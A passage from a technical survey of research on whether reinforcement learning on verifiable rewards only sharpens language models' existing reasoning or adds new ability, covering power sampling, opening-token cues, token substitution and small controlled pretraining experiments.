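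Pass@k comparisons between finished models provide little evidence on whether that advantage carries over from practised problems to others. Yang tested this directly in a small RL experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 0.10 to 0.28, but did not improve its performance on the other 293 hard training problems or on a separate test set. Yang also wrote an easier twin for each hard training problem, with the same physics in a new setting. In an ordinary RL run, the model improved by 9.6 points more on twins of problems for which it had earned rewards than on the other twins, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 18.2. The interval included zero after adjustments for the starting model's scores or for the kind of problem. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, and they don't establish the effect of longer practice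 or of practice on problems chosen to lead up to the hard ones.

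## Getting reasoning from base models without training

In the comparisons above, base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their RL-trained versions. A more direct test of sharpening is to try to raise a base model's accuracy on a single attempt without changing its weights. If the base model then matches its RL-trained version, RL only made the model do more often what it could already do. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better method might have succeeded.

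### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took the sharpening hypothesis literally. If RL only makes likely responses likelier, it should be possible to write down a sharper version of the base distribution and sample from that instead. They raise the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

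Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a problem, each with a different answer, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising these to the power $\alpha = 4$, the value Karan and Du mostly used, gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, which rescale to 87%, 11% and 2%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is. The method has no checker, so it helps only where the model already assigns higher probability to its right responses than to its wrong ones.

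Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model's outputs, but one token at a time. Suppose a response starts with word A 40% of the time and word B 60% of the time, and A has one possible continuation while B has two equally likely ones. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks B 84% of the time. Sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability picks A 61% of the time, because the one response that starts with A (0.4) is likelier than either response that starts with B (0.3 each). Karan and Du argue that sampling from this power distribution helps with reasoning, where a plausible early step can lead only to poor solutions.

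Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens. Then, ten times over, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and replaces the old version $y$ with the new version $y'$ with probability

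$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha}{p(y)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$. It then adds the next block and repeats the process.

With $N$ rewrites per block of $B$ tokens, a response of $T$ tokens takes about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens to generate as with ordinary sampling. The multiple is 8.84 for the average MATH-500 response of 679 tokens, and about 85 for a response of 6,500 tokens. Later samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and the method in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) is about 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard decoding.

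Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO runs on the MATH training set. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

| Model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of the RL gain. Low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, which means that much of the gain didn't require an elaborate sampler. The Phi result is weak evidence about RL, because that model was already instruction-tuned and GRPO barely improved it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models, but the GRPO runs had trained only on mathematics. As the number of attempts on MATH-500 grew, power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed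 ahead of GRPO and eventually matched the base model, as expected of a method that sharpens without reducing coverage.

Whether the power distribution itself produces the gains is less clear. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers don't reach it at practical budgets. In one Power-SMC run with 64 parallel responses, the final set descended from only six distinct beginnings. A simpler search, which periodically kept the most probable partial responses and copied them, largely reproduced the gains. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely, and this beat low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. The distinction matters little for the sharpening question, because all these methods use only the base model's own probabilities.

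### Fixing the first two tokens

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller intervention, supplying the first two tokens of the response and letting the base model write the rest. To find a good opening, they took 20 that the model was already likely to produce and sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 MATH training problems. They chose the opening whose continuations agreed most on the final answer, so the search did not require knowing the correct answers. The chosen opening was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright," for Qwen3-14B. They then tested each model with its chosen opening on every benchmark, sampling 32 responses per problem. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent.

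| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B base | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B base | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

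With the cue, Olmo matches its RL version on the easier mathematics but scores well below it on AIME. Qwen with the cue matches its RL version on AIME too, but that version was trained for only 300 steps and only on MATH problems, which are mostly easier than AIME, so it may have had little chance to learn anything that a cue couldn't supply.

RL itself raised the probability of these openings, from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues also had the base and RL versions of Olmo continue each other's openings. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued the RL model's openings, against 75.1% for the RL model alone. The RL model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, close to the base model's 41.7% alone. On these problems, nearly all of the gain came from how the response began. Longer responses don't explain the gain,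 because some other openings made responses about twice as long as the cue did but scored lower than no cue.

The cue seems to work because of what followed it in the training data. Olmo's developers included synthetic reasoning traces in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, and 83% of these traces open with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated the mid-training. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Olmo's base model had therefore been trained on many examples of long reasoning before RL began, and the same cue might do much less for a model pretrained only on ordinary text.

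Results from other models support that caution. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B added only 2 to 3 points. The effect of a cue also depends on the prompt. Their RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, and a cue added almost nothing. With a different prompt it scored 54.3%, and a cue raised that to 92.4%. Part of a large measured gain from RL can therefore come from using a prompt that suits the base model badly.

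### Hard competition problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested both methods with Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained the RL version directly from the base model with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 test problems. With 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

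Power sampling barely helped. Across the four years it solved about 10.9% of problems per attempt, compared with 11.7% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it did worse than ordinary sampling on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Few of a base model's responses to such problems are correct, so concentrating on its most likely responses will often favour a wrong answer, as in the three-answer example. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best sharpening strength differs between questions and depends on how the model scores correct responses relative to incorrect ones. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition may have increased because repeated text is easy to predict and power sampling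 favours probable text.

Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the RL gain for this model, far below the 86% that Karan and Du's figures give. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues used ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 as their baseline, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. But if Karan and Du's low-temperature scores were the baseline, power sampling would still recover 61% and 70% of the RL gain in their two Qwen comparisons. The rest of the difference presumably reflects different models and RL runs.

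To find where the remaining gain came from, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL models side by side on the same text. They used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the RL gain. This method is not training-free, because it runs the RL model at every step, but it let them divide the gain into parts.

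| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Force the opening "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| RL model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4 |
| None, RL model alone | 19.3 |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The RL model's later choices added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places recovered only 1.5 of those points, so the particular tokens mattered. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately, so the later choices might add less after a different opening.

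After the opening, RL apparently helps by teaching the model which word suits a particular point in the solution, which a simple rule doesn't capture, rather than just by making it check more. RL-trained models often write "Wait" and then check their work, but when Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate this with fixed rules, every rule that forced a word lowered accuracy. Inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula cut accuracy to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model itself writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the RL model were ordinary changes of wording.

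### Small changes at a few positions

Other studies also find that RL changes few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on AIME 2024. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions in the SimpleRL version and more than 83% in the stronger DAPO version. Substituting about 38 of the SimpleRL model's tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the SimpleRL model. Matching the DAPO model's accuracy of about 44% took about 280 tokens. Substituting fewer than 30 base-model tokens lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy to the base model's level.

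Most of the new choices were already plausible to the base model. Where the models differed substantially, DAPO's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the base model gave it a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on MATH-500, where RL changed the preferred token at 1% to 4% of positions, almost always to one of the base model's top five. The paper also reports that swapping in all the RL model's preferred tokens reproduced its accuracy exactly, but this was guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token. The paper's control is more informative, since random substitutions at the same positions gave no improvement.

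These findings help explain why the methods in this section can work. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution also departs from the base model mainly at sparse clusters of positions where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues could use the base model's uncertainty to predict most of the positions that RL changes, but the difficult part was choosing the right token there.

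Even if RL changes only a few tokens, that doesn't mean the base model could realistically have produced the complete solutions, since a series of familiar steps can be very unlikely as a whole. Token-level studies show that RL builds on familiar steps, but not how often the base model would have put those steps together.

### How much of the gain comes back

The table gives the share of the RL gain that each method recovered without using the RL model. The AIME figures combine all the years tested.

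| Method | Model | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 86–87% | not tested |
| Power sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 18% | about 11%, less than greedy decoding |
| Power sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 19% | none |
| Two-token cue (Wang and colleagues) | Olmo-3-7B | 109% | 54% |
| Two-token cue (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 99% | 109% |
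| Opening "Alright" (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | not tested | 35% |

On MATH-500, a good cue can recover the whole gain from RL, and power sampling recovers from a fifth to most of it. On AIME, the methods recover from none to about half of the gain, except for the Qwen3-14B model whose RL training used only MATH problems. An improvement on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a training method, with or without synthetic problems, has taken a model beyond sharpening, unless the base model was also given a suitable prompt and opening.

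The unrecovered part of the gain on AIME isn't necessarily new ability either. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the RL model 61.4%, so RL had made success much more frequent without raising coverage. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, clearly more than the RL model alone, but the 95% interval for its lead over the base model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The RL model's choices may therefore help solve more problems when the base model writes the rest.

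## Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

The comparisons so far used base models whose pretraining data are only partly known to outsiders. When such a model solves a problem only after RL, RL might have taught it something new or brought out what it learned from a close variant in pretraining. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they chose or generated themselves, so that they know what each model was trained on before RL. The central example is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), published at ICML 2026.

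### Problems with a counted number of operations

Zhang, Neubig and Yue generate arithmetic word problems from dependency graphs. Each graph is a set of quantities, with arrows from each quantity to the ones calculated from it. A program samples a graph, assigns the starting numbers and writes the problem using a story template about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. For example, a city might have three high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and two medical schools, and the question might be how many schools it has altogether. The number of arithmetic operations in the graph sets the difficulty. The same graph can be used with a different story without changing the mathematics.

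The model writes its solution as a series of definitions, one per quantity, so a program can rebuild the graph from the solution and compare it with the original. A step is right only if it uses the right inputs and gets the right value, and an attempt succeeds only if every required step and the final answer are right. This excludes correct answers reached through wrong or missing steps, but it may also reject some valid solutions, because the program compares each one with a single reference graph.

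The base model had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Its results at 128 attempts define three ranges of difficulty.

| Range | Operations | Base model within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by pretraining | 2–10 | Solves nearly all problems |
| Edge | 11–14 | Solves some |
| Hard | 15–20 | Solves almost none |

### Training just beyond the pretraining range

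Starting from this model, Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran GRPO separately on four sets of about 200,000 problems, with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. RL on each set raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems that pretraining had covered. This is sharpening, as in most of the comparisons between large models.

On problems beyond the pretraining range, results depended on the choice of RL problems. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 in both the edge and hard ranges, by up to 42 percentage points. When the RL problems had 7–10 or 17–20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising.

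The result in the hard range is the most relevant to stepping stones. The model improved on problems with 15–20 operations after practising only on shorter ones, whereas practice on the same number of problems with 17–20 operations stalled. This supports two of the claims called "beyond sharpening", because coverage rose at a stated k and training on easier problems produced an improvement that direct training did not.

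Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL adds real ability only at the model's "edge of competence", on tasks that it usually fails but sometimes solves. This follows partly from how GRPO works, since a group of attempts with no successes provides no learning signal. The finding that practice at the edge also helps with problems further out is empirical and doesn't follow from the algorithm. They suggest choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves, though their own RL runs used fixed ranges of difficulty.

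The gain in coverage of whole problems could come from sharpening individual steps, without any new kind of step. Suppose a model gets each operation right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It solves a 10-operation problem in 2.8% of attempts and a 20-operation problem in 0.08%, so its pass@128 is 97% and 10% respectively. If RL raises the reliability of each operation to 90%, pass@128 on the longer problem rises to almost 100%. More reliable steps can't be the full explanation, though, because practice on 7–10 operations should then have helped as well. The model apparently also needs practice at keeping longer solutions coherent.

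Whether problems lie at the edge of a model's competence depends on both the problems and the pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue kept the RL problems at 11–14 operations and varied the share of 8–10-operation problems in pretraining. RL helped most when that share was 20%, raising pass@128 in the hard range by more than 22 points. When the share was near zero, the reward rose little during RL. When it was above 20%, the base model was better to begin with and RL improved it less.

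Easy problems can also help when the model already earns plenty of reward. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that must follow a chain of arrows to its end. Each problem has two chains, so the answer is always one of two endpoints. They prove that RL learns to follow the chain step by step if enough training examples start near the end, and that this skill extends to longer chains. Without such examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, even though guessing between the two endpoints would be right half the time. Presumably the final reward then gives almost no information about whether any one step was good.

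### Transfer to a new context

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether RL could transfer a skill from one kind of story to another. The pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2–20 operations, but any school problems had only two. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at all lengths. RL failed to transfer the longer reasoning to school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

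The paper reports this gain, like the 42 and the 10.8 discussed below, with a percent sign, but all three are almost certainly percentage points. The appendix describes similar differences in points, and a relative gain of 42% or 60% on a success rate near zero would be barely visible. *Reproduction logbook*, a small audit that checked the released data without retraining any models, also treats the 10.8 as points.

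The 1% threshold depends on what the rare examples contain and on which problems are used in RL. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of lengths, and the model transferred substantially to them even when RL included none. When school problems made up 1% of pretraining but all had only two operations, RL on zoo problems alone produced little transfer, but making a tenth of the RL problems school problems raised pass@128 on them by more than 76 points. The threshold might also depend on the absolute number of rare examples, since 1% of this pretraining set is already 100 million tokens.

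### Adding worked solutions before RL

Mid-training can move the edge outwards before RL starts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue continued next-token training on worked solutions, mostly to problems with 11–14 operations, and then ran RL on the same range. To compare the two stages, they converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r=6$ the number of rollouts per problem and $L=2{,}048$ the length in tokens. The factor is 5/3 because RL has to generate each token and run it through a reference model as well as train on it. On the hard range, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

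The budgets in this comparison may not have matched. The paper compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems each, but by its formula those steps are equivalent to about 2.1 billion tokens. The formula assumes every rollout is the maximum length, so it overstates RL's budget if rollouts are shorter.

An appendix repeats the experiment with larger budgets. Spending 20% of the budget on mid-training and 80% on RL consistently gave the best pass@1 on the hard range, but from 8.4 billion tokens upwards, RL alone gave the highest pass@128. Mid-training's advantage in coverage therefore disappeared once RL had enough compute. Mid-training also needs worked solutions, like the supervised stage in Qu's experiments.

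### Experiments in which RL stayed within its limits

Ni and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They derived that ideal GRPO only reweights what the base model can produce, then tested this limit on transformers with 45 million parameters. The models transformed short strings, either by replacing each character according to a fixed mapping or by moving the first character to the end. After pretraining, the models went through a short supervised stage and then 60 steps of GRPO on 1,000 examples. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the type of task held out of pretraining. It also gives the largest gain from GRPO when pretraining included some examples of that type.

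| Held-out task | Accuracy after GRPO, no exposure in pretraining | Largest GRPO gain with some exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three replacements in a row, after training on one and two | 0% | 39 points |
| Strings of seven characters, after five and six | 0% | 21 points |
| The same table in a new alphabet | 0% | 30 points |
| Replacement and rotation combined | 0% | 10 points |

Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO sharpens the biases of pretraining and does not create new reasoning. The first column fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models were unable to produce the solutions before GRPO. They scored the models at a temperature of only 0.1 and didn't measure pass@k, so a model could score 0% and still succeed occasionally with more varied sampling.

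One of Ni and colleagues' own results suggests that this happened. A model pretrained only on two and three replacements scored 0% on a single replacement, but GRPO on single replacements raised its accuracy by 6 points. They explain that the longer tasks already contain the shorter one. Their results also agree with the edge-of-competence condition in one respect, since RL on two replacements improved accuracy on three, while RL on one replacement did not.

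Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, looked for conditions under which RL raises coverage. They first trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on MATH and took 64 samples per problem at a range of temperatures. RL made the models much more reliable on problems they already solved some of the time, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved no test problem that it had failed before RL. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall".

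They then reproduced the wall in a transformer of about a million parameters. In their task, the model starts in one of 20 states and applies 5 to 10 actions. A fixed table determines which state each action leads to. The model has to work out the actions from a separate series of symbols. During pretraining, each action also came with a clue that often revealed it, but in RL and testing the clue was random. The model therefore learned a mixture of the real rule and the shortcut of using the clue, and solved about 40% of new problems. GRPO on 128 problems raised its accuracy considerably but its pass@128 only slightly.

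RL raised coverage further when Qin and colleagues separately removed the misleading clues, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as many RL problems. The last result is encouraging for synthetic problems, because a generator can supply as many as needed. Even so, coverage stayed below 100%. Qin and colleagues also warn that the small number of states makes it easier to raise coverage by brute-force sampling than on real problems.

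Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) used more realistic data in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical text and three synthetic sets of worked problems. Each set had a recognisable format; two had solutions in code, and one had solutions in ordinary language. They then ran RL on GSM8K and tracked which format the models' answers used.

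In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets, nearly all answers switched to a single code format within the first pass through the RL problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came at the same time. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some of the variety and kept pass@64 stable, while pass@1 was about the same.

RL usually settled on the format that had been most accurate before RL, but in one run it settled on a less accurate format that was more common in the base model's answers, which hurt performance. RL can therefore reinforce a bad tendency that the model learned in pretraining.

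The same study also found some transfer from easy problems to harder ones. After RL on GSM8K, one of the billion-parameter models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500. On recent AIME problems pass@1 barely changed, but pass@64 rose. This fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that coverage grew only on problems pretraining had not covered well. The AIME result is weaker evidence, though, because random guessing would reach a pass@64 of about 6%.

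### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how far the RL problems are from the pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues trained on GSM8K after pretraining on millions of synthetic problems derived from GSM8K's training set, so the RL problems contained little that was new. Ni and colleagues pretrained on problems with at most two replacements and used RL on problems with three, which is 50% more. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, RL worked on problems 10% to 40% longer than the longest in pretraining and stalled on problems 70% to 100% longer.

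Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained on nine different lengths, which gave their model more opportunity to learn how short solutions extend to longer ones. They also used about 200 times as many RL problems as Ni and colleagues and measured success over 128 attempts. The best evidence that distance matters comes from comparisons within Zhang, Neubig and Yue's study that changed either the RL problems or the pretraining mixture and kept the other fixed.

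The gaps in difficulty between training problems may matter too. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses RL on tasks that combine many steps. When the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, progress on each level makes the next one learnable. Large gaps lead to long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. A single set of easier problems may therefore not be enough for a model to learn much harder problems.

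### What small models can show about large ones

Experiments on a model with 100 million parameters are enough to disprove the claim that RL can never raise coverage, but their numbers can't be carried over to a large model. Researchers can't count the operations in the hardest problem in a commercial model's pretraining data, so they have to estimate the edge of the model's competence from its success rate.

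Some effects of RL also depend on model size. In *Echo Chamber*, RL moved billion-parameter models towards different formats from smaller models with the same pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then ran RL on chess puzzles. Pass@16 rose for a 20-million-parameter model but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for larger ones. On hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A gain in average coverage in a very small model may therefore shrink in a larger one, even if RL still changes which problems the model solves.

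The general dependence on pretraining seems more likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues found that the longer a billion-parameter language model had been pretrained, the faster it improved under RL on mathematics. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* reports that after RL, a model with reasoning data in its pretraining still led models without it by an average of 19%.

These experiments probably differ most from real mathematics in what makes a problem hard. Their harder problems are usually longer versions of easy ones and use the same operations, while a hard competition problem may depend on an idea that no easier problem requires. Practice on problems at the edge of a model's ability can teach it to apply familiar reasoning to longer problems, but these experiments don't test whether it helps a model find such an idea.

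## Generated puzzles and programs that require new combinations of skills

Many hard mathematics problems need two techniques that a model may know separately but has rarely used together. Several groups have tested whether RL can teach larger pretrained models to combine techniques in this way. They generate the tasks with programs, so they can set the difficulty exactly and invent rules that the model can't have memorised.

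### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. If func_3 removes vowels and func_9 doubles every character, a model predicting func_9(func_3("tiger")) has to work out "tgr" and then "ttggrr". A model that hasn't learned the functions can't solve the problem, because it can't guess what they do from their names. Nesting more functions makes the problem harder.

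Yuan and colleagues first taught single functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The model solved single-function problems with the function's code in the prompt. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. They used the resulting model as the base for their RL experiments. One RL run used single functions, another used pairs, and a third used an equal mixture of both. All three rewarded only the correct final string. The tests used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but had not practised in RL.

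RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on three or more nested functions. After RL on pairs, the model solved 64% of new pairs. When the training included pairs, accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to about 15% on four, although the model had not been trained on either.

On these deeper problems, the RL model's lead grew with more attempts, whereas on mathematics benchmarks such leads usually shrink. With five nested functions, the model trained on singles and pairs led the base model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, or about 64 of the 256 test problems. The lead shrank on single functions and pairs, most of which the base model could solve given many attempts, so a benchmark that mixed all these depths could hide the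 gain on deeper problems. The result supports the claim that training on easier problems increased the share of deeper problems the model could solve within a stated number of attempts.

More reliable use of the single functions can't explain the improvement. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time should get three in a row right about 73% of the time, but the model trained on single functions scored near zero. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the base model's failures ignored the composition, and more than 35% misread its structure. After RL on pairs of functions, no response ignored the composition, and the most common fault was a mistake within a single function.

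It is less certain how new this ability was. Llama's pretraining data probably contained many nested function calls, and the first stage then trained it heavily on problems with only one function. RL on pairs may have partly restored an ability that this fine-tuning had suppressed. The base model also solved some pairs before RL began, so RL had correct attempts to reinforce.

Supervised training on the same pairs worked much less well. In each round, the model attempted the problems and then trained on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions. One possible reason is that a response can sometimes reach the right answer without applying both functions. For example, removing the vowels from "rhythm" changes nothing, so a response that skips this step still gets the right answer, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model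 to skip the step. RL also makes wrong responses less likely, including those that skip a necessary step.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar difference in an artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules, where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning on correct samples produced many invalid shortcuts and soon stopped helping. The model trained with RL solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. During training, it first became more reliable at single rewrites and then learned to combine several into one step. It learned these combinations only if pretraining had organised the rules into procedures, and exposure to the individual rules wasn't enough.

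Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, a task in which a model has to reach a target using arithmetic on a given set of numbers. For example, 3, 5 and 20 can make 35 as 3 × 5 + 20. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks and then used RL only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was about 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. On four-number problems, the model trained with pairs reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. These are average accuracies over 32 attempts, so they don't show whether coverage rose.

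RL on Countdown itself also produces some transfer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found transfer to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

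### More reliable steps or a new skill

Sometimes RL on the separate steps is enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making each step more reliable can bring problems within reach that a model could not solve before. If a solution needs $M$ steps and step $j$ succeeds independently with probability $p_j$, the whole solution succeeds with probability

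$$P=\prod_{j=1}^{M}p_j.$$

With ten steps, the success rate rises from about 3% to about 60% when the reliability of each step rises from 70% to 95%.

They tested this on four artificial algebraic systems. One combines triples of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. For example, combining BDZ with CAB gives DDA. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, already instruction-tuned or similarly trained, practised only single operations with GRPO for 100 steps. The test had 800 problems, each with two to five operations.

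Of the problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row before RL, it solved 22.6% on at least an eighth of attempts after RL, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. Resampling can't explain such a large change, because a model with a 2.3% success rate, the upper limit after 128 failures, would almost never succeed 16 times in the next 128 attempts.

Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on how reliable the steps were at the start. The table applies the formula to a ten-step problem.

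| Reliability of each step | Success on one attempt | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0006% | 0.08% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 60% | nearly 100% |

If RL raises the reliability of each step from 0.70 to 0.95, pass@128 barely changes and the gain looks like sharpening. If reliability starts at 0.30, the same kind of training turns a practically unsolvable problem into an easy one. RL sharpens the individual steps in both cases, but in the second it also makes the model much more likely to solve the whole problem within 128 attempts. This training can't supply a step that the model never takes, so it wouldn't help with a problem that requires an unfamiliar idea.

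Wang and colleagues use a cutoff of 128 attempts, so some of the problems they count as new would be solvable with more sampling. In their example, five steps that each succeed with probability 0.3 give an overall success rate of 0.24%. A model with that success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would solve the problem within 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time.

Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the average reward started near zero even on single operations and the checker required an exact match.

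Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models largely avoided this. The experiment had no run trained directly on multi-step problems, so it can't show that practicing the parts works better than direct training.

### When practice on the parts is not enough

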